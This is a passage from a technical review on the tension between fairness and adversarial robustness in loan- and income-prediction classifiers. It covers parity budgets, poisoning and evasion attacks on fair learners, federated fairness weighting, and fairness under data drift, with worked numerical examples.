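Since adversarial training left the original DPD in place, Rivas and Frank added an explicit limit on it. Let q be the average predicted probability of a high income among men minus the average among women, computed on the attacked training records. The limit is q² ≤ τ, where τ is the budget. Training minimizes

adversarial loss + λ × g + (μ/2) × max(g, 0)², where g = q² − τ.

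Here g is the amount by which the model exceeds its budget, and λ and μ set how much that excess counts. After each pass through the data, the procedure updates them:

- λ becomes λ + g, or zero if that sum is negative.
- μ doubles if the model is still over budget and the excess is more than a quarter of what it was one pass earlier.

In an invented example, a run has a budget of 0.015 and starts from λ = 0 and μ = 1. After the first pass, the gap q is 0.20, so g = 0.20² − 0.015 = 0.025 and λ rises to 0.025. After the second pass, q is 0.18 and g is 0.017. The excess has shrunk too little, so μ doubles to 2 and λ rises to 0.042. Both changes give more weight to reducing the gap in the next pass. After the third pass, q is 0.11, g is −0.003, and λ falls to 0.039. At the end, the procedure keeps the version with the lowest loss under attack among those that met the budget on held-out data.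 All 30 budgeted runs produced at least one version that met it.

A developer who uses a fixed weight on fairness finds out only afterwards how large a gap it allows. A budget sets the largest allowed gap in advance, but it applies to predicted probabilities, not decisions. Lowering some men's probabilities from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, would shrink q without changing any decisions at a threshold of 0.5. A budget of 0.015 permits a probability gap of √0.015, or 12.2 points. The resulting models had a DPD of 9 to 10 points, but DPD could exceed the permitted probability gap in other data.

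At this budget, DPD was about half that of plain adversarial training. Balanced accuracy under attack was also lower, by 4.59 points for the logistic model and 3.11 for the network, though both stayed more accurate than the ordinary models under the same attack. If few people falsify their records, the comparison without an attack matters more, and in that comparison the budgeted models scored 7.3 and 4.0 points below the ordinary ones.

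The budget did not make the models more vulnerable to attack. The attack success rate was 1.9% for the logistic model and 3.0% for the network, both slightly lower than with plain adversarial training. However, Cresswell cites research in which fairness interventions moved the decision boundary closer to people.

Rivas and Frank did not train an ordinary model under the same budget, so their experiment cannot show whether parity reduces performance more in a robust model than in an ordinary one. They also did not test a fixed fairness weight, so the only advantage they can claim for the adjustable one is convenience.

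### Why tighter parity reversed the other gap

The next table gives the results for all five budgets at radius 0.3.

| Budget τ | Logistic: balanced accuracy | Logistic: DPD | Logistic: EOpp | Network: balanced accuracy | Network: DPD | Network: EOpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 70.67 | 15.37 | 9.76 | 73.07 | 14.81 | 1.75 |
| 0.020 | 69.19 | 11.92 | 2.95 | 72.11 | 12.18 | −3.34 |
| 0.015 | 67.30 | 9.17 | −2.74 | 71.09 | 9.59 | −9.79 |
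| 0.010 | 65.33 | 6.26 | −8.12 | 69.89 | 7.27 | −14.33 |
| 0.005 | 58.98 | 0.25 | −19.87 | 66.95 | 2.91 | −22.50 |

As the budget tightens, DPD shrinks towards zero, while EOpp changes sign and then grows in magnitude. At the tightest budget, the logistic model approves men and women at almost the same rate, but a high-earning woman is 20 percentage points more likely to be approved than a high-earning man.

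The identity that links the two measures explains the reversal. A group's approval rate is the sum of its correct and its false approvals:

approval rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where π is the share of high earners in the group. Now imagine a third group with the men's share of high earners and the women's TPR and FPR. The men's approval rate differs from this group's only because of the error rates, by

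π(men) × EOpp + (1 − π(men)) × (FPR gap).

The imagined group's approval rate differs from the women's only because of the share of high earners, by

(π(men) − π(women)) × (TPR(women) − FPR(women)).

DPD is the sum of the two differences. The following table shows the calculation using the rates that Rivas and Frank report for unaltered records, with the budget at 0.015. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

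| Part of DPD, in points | Logistic, adversarial | Logistic, with budget | Network, adversarial | Network, with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the TPR gap (EOpp) | 5.4 | −0.9 | 2.7 | −2.7 |
| From the FPR gap | 5.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| From the share of high earners | 7.6 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| DPD | 18.5 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

The last part shrinks only if the model gets worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones, so treating equally qualified men and women alike does not reduce it. Under the budget, the models got slightly better at telling these women apart. DPD can fall below about 8 points in the logistic model, or 11 in the network, only if the first two parts add up to less than zero, which requires women to have a higher true-positive rate than men, a higher false-positive rate, or both. The network is better at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones,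 so its last part is larger and its EOpp changed sign at a looser budget.

Rivas and Frank also state that EOpp changes sign exactly when women's true-positive rate (TPR) gains more on men's than the original gap between them. In the logistic model, women's TPR rose by 4.5 points and men's fell by 15.8, a relative gain of 20.3 points against an original gap of 17.3, so most of the change was a loss for men. Men's approval rate fell by 8.4 points while women's rose by only 1.0, so about 90% of the reduction in DPD came from approving fewer men. A lender who reported only the smaller DPD would leave out that hardly any more women got loans.

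The budget at which the gap changes sign is uncertain. Near the crossing, the variation between seeds was larger than the average gap, and at a budget of 0.015 one of the three logistic runs still favoured men. Of the 24 paths traced by individual runs, 18 crossed zero. The identity holds for any data, so the conflict should appear wherever the groups differ in their share of positive outcomes and the model predicts well. The size of the effect and the loss of accuracy were measured on a single benchmark, released in 1996, with one binary protected attribute.

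The attack is also artificial. It can raise a person's years of education while leaving "high school" in the category field, which a simple consistency check would catch. It also makes high earners look poorer, which no loan applicant would do. An attack that only pushed people towards approval could affect the gaps differently.

### Earlier attempts to train for both

Sun, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Fair and Robust Classification* (2022), tried making a classifier fair first and then robust, as well as the reverse. Neither order worked because the second step tended to undo the first. In particular, adding a defence against altered inputs to a fair model made the model unfair again. They also found that leaving the protected attribute out of training removed neither the disparity nor the conflict between fairness and robustness, which is consistent with the 19-point DPD of models that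 never received sex as an input.

Sun, Wu and colleagues proposed two methods, FROC-IN and FROC-PRE, that handle fairness and robustness together. FROC-IN adds one penalty for unequal approval rates and another for errors on attacked inputs. FROC-PRE changes the training data. It estimates how much each possible change would help, then flips the labels that would most improve fairness and adds the most useful attacked examples. It repeats this until the model meets preset limits for both fairness and robustness. They report only small losses of accuracy. But a bank that flipped labels would be recording some borrowers who defaulted as having repaid.

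*FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) trains neural networks on tabular data so that the average distance to the decision boundary is similar across groups. Rejected people in each group then need to change by about the same amount to be accepted. The method also increases the average distance for everyone, to make attacks harder. Even when the average distances are equal, one group can still have many more members right beside the boundary, which is the problem Nanda and colleagues pointed out.

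### Attacks on fairness itself

The attacks discussed so far aim to cause wrong predictions. An attacker could also alter inputs to widen the gap between groups, for instance to profit from biased decisions or to discredit a lender. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* that a model that resists one kind of attack will also better resist the other. Chai and Wang (2023) made an earlier version of this argument, with proofs and experiments, in *To be Robust and to be Fair*.

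If men have the higher approval rate, an attack on fairness raises every man's score and lowers every woman's. An attack on accuracy raises the scores of people who would default and lowers the scores of those who would repay. The two attacks move scores in the same direction for men who would default and women who would repay, so training against attacks on accuracy directly protects these two groups against attacks on fairness. The attacks move scores in opposite directions for men who would repay and women who would default.

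Chai and Wang cover these remaining cases by assuming that the model is smooth, meaning that its sensitivity to changes varies little between similar people. For a man and a woman whom the model correctly approves, they derive the bound

change in his score under an attack on accuracy ≤ change in her score under an attack on fairness + √n × α × K × (sum of the distances between them over all steps),

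where n is the number of input features, α is the attack's step size and K limits how fast the model's gradient can change. A similar bound runs from robust accuracy to robust fairness. The results are useful only if the man has a close counterpart among the women and the model is very smooth. With the 102 features that Rivas and Frank used, ten steps of 0.01, and both K and the distance equal to 1, the last term is about 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the bound would then rule out nothing.

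The experiments give stronger support than the bound does. Chai and Wang attacked the fairness of small neural networks on four datasets: Adult Income, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, German credit data, and the CelebA face photographs. After ordinary training, a perturbation of 0.1 on CelebA widened the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 3 percentage points to 86. Standard fairness methods did not help against such attacks. Adversarial training against attacks meant to cause errors slowed the growth of the gaps, and combining it with a fairness method slowed it further. A network trained on Adult Income against attacks on fairness also kept more of its accuracy under attacks meant to cause errors.

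Chai and Wang's combined method resembles Rivas and Frank's budgeted training, except that it gives fairness a fixed weight. Chai and Wang measured how far an attacker could widen the gaps between protected groups, while Rivas and Frank also measured the gaps without an attack.

### Why some studies find harm and others find help

In Rivas and Frank's results, adversarial training widens the gaps between groups in some conditions and narrows them in others. For the logistic model without an attack, it raised the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates from about 20 points under ordinary training to 25. Under attack, it lowered the sum from 34 to 26 because it prevented many false approvals of men. For the network, the sum hardly changed without an attack and fell from 29 to 20 under one. Measuring equalized odds on unaltered records would therefore suggest that adversarial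 training harms fairness, as Sooksatra and Rivas concluded, but measuring it under attack would suggest the opposite. By DPD, the training looks harmless on unaltered records and helpful under attack.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on how fair the model was beforehand. Rivas and Frank began with ordinary models that already had a large gap, which adversarial training mostly preserved, whereas Sun, Wu and colleagues began with models that had already been made fair. Further training that rewards only correct predictions under attack does not penalise unfairness, so a fair model can drift back towards the gap in the data. A bank that has already narrowed the gap between men and women would therefore need to keep the fairness constraint while it trains against false entries, and then check the true-positive rates of both sexes on honest applications.

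## Does making a model fairer make it easier to attack?

A fairness constraint could help an attacker in two ways. It can move the decision boundary closer to more people, so that smaller false entries change the decision (evasion). It can also increase the influence of a small group's training records, which helps anyone able to corrupt those records (poisoning). The evidence is stronger for poisoning than for evasion.

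### How equal error rates can move the boundary into a crowd

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied evasion in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, using the kind of model that Xu and colleagues used to explain the gaps between classes. The model represents each person by a single number. One group is tightly clustered, with mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1. The other is the same size but more spread out, with a higher mean μ₊ and standard deviation K > 1. The classifier assigns everyone below a threshold to the tight group and everyone above it to the spread-out group. An attacker can shift anyone's number by up to ε. The classifier counts as fair if its error rate is the same in both groups.

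With d = μ₊ − μ₋, Tran and colleagues derive three thresholds:

- Fair: μ₋ + d/(K + 1)
- Ordinary: μ₋ − d/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) × √(d² + 2(K² − 1) ln K)
- Robust: μ₋ − (d − (K² + 1)ε)/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) × √((d − 2ε)² + 2(K² − 1) ln K)

The fair threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means, which makes the error rates equal. The ordinary threshold minimizes the average error without an attack, and the robust threshold minimizes it under attack. When ε is zero, the ordinary and robust thresholds are the same.

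Suppose the means are −1 and 1, the standard deviations are 1 and 3, and ε is 0.2.

| | Fair | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.50 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Tight group's error, no attack | 30.9% | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Spread-out group's error, no attack | 30.9% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| Average error, no attack | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| Average error, under attack | 35.7% | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| Boundary error | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
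| Average distance to the threshold | 1.79 | 1.99 | 2.06 |

The ordinary classifier makes most of its errors in the spread-out group. The fair classifier equalizes the error rates by moving the threshold towards the middle of the tight group, while the robust classifier moves it the other way. The error under attack is 35.7% for the fair classifier and 27.9% for the ordinary one. About three-quarters of that difference is error that the fair classifier makes even without an attack, and the rest is boundary error. The attack success rate is 7.0% for the fair classifier and 3.8% for the ordinary one.

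An attack of this size can flip a correct decision only for someone within 0.2 of the threshold. In the tight group, 3.0% of people are classified correctly and are that close to the ordinary threshold, compared with 7.4% for the fair threshold. The share in the spread-out group hardly changes. The fair classifier therefore stops being fair under attack, with an error of 38.2% in the tight group and 33.2% in the spread-out group.

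Tran and colleagues also prove that no threshold between the two means has a smaller average distance to the data than the fair one. If the two groups are equally large and have equal error rates, as many members of the tight group are above the threshold as members of the spread-out group are below it. Half of all people are therefore above the threshold, so it is the median, which has the smallest average distance to the data. This argument works for distributions of any shape, but it generally fails when the groups differ in size.

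A weaker fairness constraint reduces robustness less. Tran and colleagues consider training that minimizes the sum of the two groups' error rates plus λ times the gap between them. In the example, λ = 0.25 puts the threshold at 0.12. The gap shrinks from 36.5 points to 25.4, and the error under attack rises only to 29.4%. Once λ reaches 0.5, the gap is zero and increasing λ further changes nothing.

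### How far the result carries

In this model, the protected group is the label itself, so "fairness" means equal error rates for the two labels (no class-wise disparity). The usual group measures don't fit here. A perfect classifier would have a demographic parity difference of 100 points, because it would give only positive decisions to one group and only negative decisions to the other. Equal opportunity could not be measured, because one group would contain no positive cases.

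The conflict also depends on the difference in spread between the two groups. If both groups had the same standard deviation, all three thresholds would be at the midpoint, and making the model fairer would not reduce its robustness. The proof covers only moderate differences in spread, up to a ratio of about 3.6 in the example.

Tran and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in neural networks by training three kinds of image network with a penalty on the difference between each group's average loss and the overall average. They used UTKFace photographs, for which the networks predicted either one of five ethnic categories or one of nine age bins, as well as CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. The labels again served as the groups. As the penalty increased, the gaps between groups shrank, but natural error generally rose and the average distance to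 the boundary fell. Replacing the penalty with extra weight on the groups with the largest losses gave similar results.

They estimated distance to the boundary by the difference between a network's two highest output probabilities, so a network that had only become less confident would also seem closer to its boundary. Actual attacks give better evidence. With a 13-layer network on the ethnicity task, boundary errors were up to 9% larger in the fair models than in the ordinary ones. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, it is much smaller than the rise of about 70% in the worked example.

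Even with adversarial training, a larger fairness penalty brought the boundary closer to the data at a given training radius. A larger radius made the networks more robust at every fairness penalty tested, but also caused more errors on unaltered images. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost robustness by accepting lower accuracy.

Tran and colleagues also propose a remedy that takes less computation: changing the loss function. Ordinary losses grow without limit as a misclassified example gets farther from the boundary. The common logarithmic loss, for instance, is about 1.0 for an example on the wrong side by 0.5 and 4.0 for one on the wrong side by 4. A few distant errors can thus dominate a group's average loss, and a fairness penalty then moves the boundary a long way to reduce them. The "ramp" loss is capped at 1, so both errors count equally. In most of their comparisons,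 networks with this loss were both fairer and more robust than networks with the usual one. The cap can't remove the whole conflict, because the fair threshold of −0.50 in the earlier example comes from counting errors, which already gives every error the same weight.

### When fairness moves the boundary away from people

With real protected groups, a constraint can have the opposite effect. Suppose women's scores at a bank follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a false entry can raise a score by 0.2. If the bank approves 20% of women, another 6.1% of women are rejected but score close enough to the threshold that a false entry would get them approved. Raising the approval rate to 50% moves the threshold to the middle of the curve, and that share grows to 7.9%. Raising the rate again, from 50% to 80%, shrinks the share to 5.1%. Both changes raise the approval rate by 30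 points, but vulnerability rises or falls depending on whether the threshold moves to a part of the curve with more women or fewer.

This may explain why the parity budget of Rivas and Frank lowered the attack success rate of adversarially trained models, though by less than half a point. The budget worked mainly by making the models approve fewer men. They already approved well under half of the men, so the threshold probably moved farther into the tail of the men's score distribution, where there are fewer men.

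*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compares how eight methods for reducing bias change decisions on tabular data, but it doesn't show how they affect attacks. All eight tended to lower the privileged group's approval rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, and to raise the disadvantaged group's. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's approval rate rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of the tasks. In earlier work on images and language, such methods had usually made performance worse for both groups. If a method moves the decision boundary in opposite directions for two groups, one group can become easier to attack while the other becomes harder, and an average over both would hide this.

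The evidence Cresswell cites that making a model fairer moves its decision boundary closer to people comes from Tran and colleagues, so it doesn't settle what happens with real protected groups. The effect also depends on how fairness is defined. FaiR-N, for example, directly adjusts the groups' distances to the boundary, so it aims for both fairness and robustness.

### Why a small group's records give an attacker leverage

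A poisoning attack corrupts the training data. An ordinary learner counts every record equally, so a few corrupted records about a small group have little effect. A fair learner compares rates between groups, and a single record changes a small group's rate more than a large group's, so the same few records can have a larger effect.

Suppose an attacker adds 100 records to the invented loan data. All describe women who repaid but whose applications look like those of defaulters, so the model rejects them. In the recorded data, women's true-positive rate falls from 140/200 = 70% to 140/300 = 47%, and the gap to men's 80% grows from 10 points to 33. An ordinary learner can leave the new records misclassified, which adds only 100 errors among 1,600 records. A learner that must equalize the recorded rates has to close the gap, and one way is to reject another 200 men who would repay, which lowers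 men's rate to 47% too. But the rate for real women is still 70%, so the model has become less accurate and is now unfair to men, although it satisfies equal opportunity on its training data.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give an exact limit on this leverage for approval rates. If an attacker controls a share α of the training data and a group makes up a share r of the genuine data, the attacker can change a fixed model's recorded approval rate for that group by at most

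α / ((1 − α) × r + α).

With 5% of the data, the limit is 7 points for a group that makes up two-thirds of applicants, 14 points for one that makes up a third, and 51 points for one that makes up 5%.

### Poisoned fair learners

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this leverage on the Adult Income dataset and on the COMPAS records, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared ordinary logistic regression with versions constrained to meet equalized odds. The attacker adds poisoned records equal to 10% of the clean data, all based on real people's records. In the weaker attack, the attacker only chooses which records to add, as a dishonest data supplier might. In the stronger attack, the attacker can also flip their labels.

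The attack builds its set of records one at a time:

1. Score every available record by the current model's loss on it, plus a weighted estimate of how far copies of the record would widen the fairness gap.
2. Add the record with the highest score.
3. Update a stand-in model on the clean data and the new record, then repeat.

The table gives test accuracy, in percent, after the most damaging attack of each kind. The constrained models differ in how large a gap in error rates they are allowed on their training data.

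| | Ordinary | Gap up to 10 points | Gap up to 1 point | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no attack | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| COMPAS, chosen records | 87.6 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| COMPAS, chosen records and flipped labels | 84.8 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 68.3 |
| Adult, no attack | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| Adult, chosen records | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Adult, chosen records and flipped labels | 89.3 | 85.5 | 80.9 | 81.1 |

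On COMPAS, an attack that selected real, correctly labelled records lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6 points and that of the model with a 1-point fairness limit by 20 points. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary model, which faced only one attack while the fair models faced several. But even the attack designed for ordinary models reduced the 1-point model's accuracy to 78.0%. On Adult, flipped labels reduced the accuracy of the two strictest models to about 81%, no better than always predicting a low income.

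Chang and colleagues conclude that exact fairness leads to the largest drop in accuracy. On COMPAS, the exactly fair model ended with the lowest accuracy, but it also started lower than the model with the 1-point limit, whose accuracy dropped more. The exactly fair model also came from a different method, which adjusts the decisions of a finished model.

The attacks also reduced fairness. When the attacker only chose records, the 1-point COMPAS model's gap on test data rose from 6 points to 37, while the ordinary model's rose from 21 to 26, so the constrained model ended up less fair than the unconstrained one. Even an unskilled attacker can cause this. On Adult, flipping the labels of randomly chosen records raised the 1-point model's gap from 4 points to 24 but left the ordinary model's gap almost unchanged, at 8.

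The strongest attack put most of its poison into the smallest combination of group and label, which on COMPAS was Black defendants with the positive label. The clean training data held about 150 such records, and the attacker could add 211. The ordinary model misclassified nearly all the poisoned records, so it was in effect ignoring them. The 1-point model classified about 20% of them correctly, and about 40% when the attacker added twice as many, while its accuracy on clean data fell.

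Cresswell writes that giving underrepresented groups extra influence can make them more vulnerable. In these experiments, the constraint shifted the damage to the majority. The ordinary COMPAS model lost more accuracy on Black defendants, but the fair models lost more on white defendants because they lowered accuracy on the majority to match the corrupted minority data.

These effects are this large partly because of how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. They removed the 40% of COMPAS records that were hardest to classify, which raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 67% to 94%. Removing them also cut the share of Black defendants with the positive label from about 17% to 7%, making the most exposed group much smaller. The attacker could then choose from the removed records. On Adult, where they removed only 10% of the records, choosing records this way did much less harm.

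Attackers can also damage the fairness of models trained without a fairness constraint. Chan (2025) proves in *Adversarial Bias* that a small share of crafted training records can make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, as unfair as possible. In experiments on several datasets and other kinds of model, the attack caused more unfairness than earlier attacks and reduced accuracy by about as much or slightly more. Dropping the fairness constraint therefore removes one thing attackers can exploit, but it doesn't protect fairness from poisoning.

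### What no learner can prevent

A better learning algorithm might seem to be the answer. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that there are limits to what any algorithm can do. Their attacker knows everything about the learner and the data and can replace a random share α of the records with anything. They show that for every learner there is some problem on which, at least half the time, the attacker can force a demographic parity difference that exceeds the best achievable one by at least

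α / (2 × the smaller group's share),

up to a maximum of 100 points. With 1% of the data corrupted, this is 5 points for a group that makes up 10% of the population and 25 points for one that makes up 2%. The learner's accuracy can still be the best possible, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would notice nothing. For equal opportunity, the decisive quantity is the share of people who both belong to the group and have the positive label, the same kind of small cell in which the attack of Chang and colleagues put most of its poison.

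More data doesn't help, because the proof constructs two populations that need different classifiers, and the attacker corrupts the data so that both look the same. Any learner must be wrong about at least one of them. These results describe worst cases, with specially built problems and a limited choice of classifiers, so they don't predict what will happen to a particular bank. They apply to every learner, with or without a fairness constraint. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that the learner in their proof has only one dataset of unknown quality, and that even a small trusted dataset can greatly improve performance on corrupted data.

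Blum and colleagues partly solved this problem by letting the classifier make some decisions at random. For demographic parity, the extra error is then at most proportional to α, as it is without any fairness constraint. Suppose women are a third of applicants, and an attacker who controls 5% of the data has shifted their recorded approval rate by 14 points. The learner can restore parity by changing the decisions for a random 14% of women, which affects fewer than 5% of all applicants. Although an attacker can shift a smaller group's rate further, correcting that rate affects fewer people.

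The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on the fairness measure. For equal opportunity, the extra error can grow with √α, where α is the corrupted share of the data, so corrupting 1% could reduce accuracy by around 10 percentage points. For equalized odds, the loss can be large even when α is small. Suppose women are only 2% of a bank's applicants, and an attacker adds a copy of each woman's record with the opposite outcome. Each woman now appears once as a good payer and once as a defaulter, so any model's true-positive rate for women equals its false-positive rate for them. Equal opportunity only requires men and women to have the same true-positive rate, so the bank can approve women at random at the men's rate and still make useful decisions about men. Equalized odds requires the false-positive rates to match too. Men's two rates must then also be equal, so the model can no longer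 distinguish men who would repay from men who would default.

This agrees with experiments by Chang and colleagues, who imposed equalized odds. The attacks succeeded even though their fair classifiers already made some decisions at random.

### When the fairness score sets an attacker's influence

In federated learning, banks can train a model together without sharing customer records. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. Some servers give more weight to banks whose copies are fairer. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) examines how a malicious bank could exploit this weighting to spread a biased but accurate model.

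An earlier rule, FairFed, gives more weight to banks whose fairness gap is close to the average of all banks, so an attacker can gain weight by matching the average instead of being fair. Trivedi and colleagues tried this attack with three banks, and it worked poorly. On German credit data, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%, and its model had a fairness gap of 15 points, compared with 70 in an attack that only maximized the gap. The honest banks reported gaps of zero, so the attacker had to become almost fair to match them.

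Their own rule, Fairis, uses each bank's equal-opportunity gap F, measured from 0 to 1, without reference to the average:

weight of bank k = (η − F of bank k) / (sum of η − F over all banks),

where η is slightly above 1. With η = 1.01 and gaps of 0.55, 0.2 and 0.2, the most biased bank gets 0.46/2.08 = 22% of the weight instead of a third. The server also limits the size of each bank's update, because an attacker could otherwise make up for a low weight by sending a larger change. Computer-checked proofs confirm that a larger gap always means less weight and that every bank keeps some.

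On Taiwanese credit data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 41% in one attack, from 33.3% to 19.8%, and by 54% in a stronger one, to 15.2%. The attacker's accuracy stayed within 4 points of normal in both attacks, so an accuracy check would probably have missed them. In a weaker attack, Fairis cut the attacker's weight by only 20%. On Adult Income, the attacker got slightly more than a third of the weight in all but the strongest attack, because the honest banks' models were even less fair on their own data.

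Reducing the attacker's weight did not necessarily make the honest banks fairer. In the strongest attack on the Taiwanese data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight to 4.8%, but the honest banks' gaps stayed between 41 and 54 points under every rule. Trivedi and colleagues also did not test FairTrade, a rival method. In another study's attack on the Adult data, the gap was 5 points with FairTrade and 44 with FairFed.

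Fairis also relies on local gaps, which can hide unfairness across banks. Suppose one bank approves all its creditworthy applicants, 99 men and one woman, and another rejects all its creditworthy applicants, one man and 99 women. Both banks report a gap of zero, but the gap for their combined applicants is 98 points.

The most serious weakness is that the server has to trust the reported scores. If two honest banks report gaps of 0.5 and an attacker falsely reports zero, the attacker gets 1.01/2.03, or about half, of the total weight. A rule that ignored fairness and weighted the banks equally would give it a third.

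## Does a fair model stay fair when the data change?

A bank's loan model can become unfair without an attacker, because next year's applicants differ from this year's. Whether this happens depends on what changes and on how the bank measures fairness. The table shows two invented loan models, one with equal approval rates for men and women and one with equal error rates. This year, 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply would repay. Next year, 50% of each group would. The bank leaves both models unchanged.

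| | Equal approval rates | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, men / women | 70% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| False-positive rate, men / women | 20% / 30% | 20% / 20% |
| Approved this year, men / women | 50% / 50% | 56% / 44% |
| Approved next year, men / women | 45% / 55% | 50% / 50% |
| DPD, this year | 0 points | 12 points |
| DPD, next year | −10 points | 0 points |

The same shift opens a 10-point gap in the model that satisfied demographic parity and closes a 12-point gap in the other. The true-positive and false-positive rates stay constant because the shift doesn't change what good payers or defaulters look like. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare only these rates, so the shift cannot affect them. Demographic parity compares approval rates, which also depend on how many people would repay, so it can fail. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability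 Shift* (2026) proves that, for a fixed classifier, such shifts cannot affect some fairness criteria but can affect others.

Equal opportunity can fail when the make-up of a group changes. Suppose the bank approves 90% of creditworthy women who are employees but only 50% of those who are self-employed. If a quarter of creditworthy women are self-employed, the true-positive rate for women is 80%, the same as men's. If that share rises to half, the rate falls to 70%, 10 points below men's.

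If only the ratio of women to men changes, neither measure changes, because both compare rates within groups. The overall approval rate does change, unless the two groups have the same rate. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses this link between fairness and stability to guarantee that a classifier trained to stay stable as the mix of groups varies is also fair for every mix. This guarantee would not help with the rise in self-employment, which happens inside one group.

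### Limits on how far the gap can move

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive upper limits on how unfair a fixed model can become if the shift itself is limited. When only the shares who would repay change, the limit for two groups is

|new DPD| ≤ |old DPD| + sum over groups of (change in share who would repay) × |TPR − FPR|.

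For the model with equal approval rates, this gives 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 10 points, which equals the observed gap. For the model with equal error rates, it gives 24 points, although the gap closed. The formula doesn't account for direction, so it gives the worst case, in which the two groups' approval rates move apart.

The limit also implies that accuracy has a drawback. A model that separates good payers from defaulters well has a large difference between its TPR and FPR, so its approval rates change a lot when repayment rates change.

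For covariate shift, where the applications change but people with a given application repay as often as before, Chen and colleagues derive

|new DPD| ≤ |old DPD| + sum over groups of √(a × (1 − a) × V).

Here a is the group's original approval rate. V measures how unevenly the group's applications change, and is the variance of the ratio of each application's frequency after the shift to its frequency before. Suppose the bank approves half of all women, and the self-employed go from a quarter of them to half. The ratio is 2 for self-employed women and 2/3 for employees, so V is 1/3 and, under the limit, the gap can grow by up to 29 points. If the bank approves 60% of the employees and 20% of the self-employed, the actual change is 10 points.

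Chen and colleagues compared these limits with real changes in about 1.6 million American Community Survey records, prepared with the Folktables benchmark. They trained simple models to predict incomes above $50,000 in each state in 2014 and tested them on the same state in 2018. Over time, the share of high earners shifted much more than any of the features, so they used the limit for changing base rates. This limit was above the real change in DPD, as it should be, and of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the features shifted more, and the limit for changing features was useful only for some approval thresholds.

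A bank relying on such a guarantee would have to know in advance how large the shift could be. It would also have to know the kind of shift, because each formula assumes that only one thing changes. A recession changes both applications and repayment, and Chen and colleagues note that adding their two limits together does not cover that case.

### Does more drift mean more unfairness?

*Is It Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2025) tested on five datasets whether drift reliably causes unfairness. If it did, a bank could monitor its input data and check fairness only when the data changed.

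| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attribute | Source of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course NWF | 1,427 | Pass or fail | Citizenship | Later years, including 2020 |
| University course ITF | 1,246 | Pass or fail | Citizenship | Later years, including 2020 |
| Bank account fraud | 319,672 | Fraud or not | Age | Later months |
| Adult Income | 45,063 | Income above $50,000 | Gender | Artificial |
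| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years | Race | Artificial |

The fraud records are synthetic but derived from real ones. Adult Income and COMPAS have no dates, so Deho and colleagues simulated drift by altering the most important features at random across groups.

Deho and colleagues tested seven fairness algorithms. Three change the training data: suppression removes information about the group, reweighing changes how much each record counts, and the disparate impact remover adjusts feature values to make the groups look alike. Two act during training. The prejudice remover penalizes predictions that depend on the group, while adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess the group from the classifier's predictions and trains the classifier to prevent it from guessing correctly. ("Adversarial" here does not mean altered inputs.) The last two adjust a finished model's decisions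 to equalize error rates. The researchers combined the seven algorithms with four ordinary learning methods where possible, which gave 22 fair models. They trained each model on 200 resampled versions of the earliest data and tested it on two later periods, using ten fairness measures.

To measure drift, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance between a feature's distributions P and Q in two periods:

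√( (KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)) / 2 ), where M is the average of P and Q.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The rise in self-employed women from a quarter to a half would give a distance of 0.22. Deho and colleagues treated 0.1 as significant, a threshold they took from a company that sells drift monitoring. They calculated the distance separately for the privileged and unprivileged groups, took the difference, and averaged it over the six most important features. They call the result differential covariate drift.

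Differential drift did not predict how fairness changed. In one university course, it was 0.15 before the pandemic and 0.20 in 2020 for a model that used the disparate impact remover. The unprivileged group's data had drifted more both times, yet the difference in error rates went against that group by 6 points before the pandemic and favoured it by 7 points in 2020. The gap in equalized odds was also smaller in 2020, at 5 points rather than 7, although the differential drift was larger. Deho and colleagues report similar patterns across datasets, models and measures, and conclude that neither the size nor the direction of drift correlates with the size or direction of unfairness.

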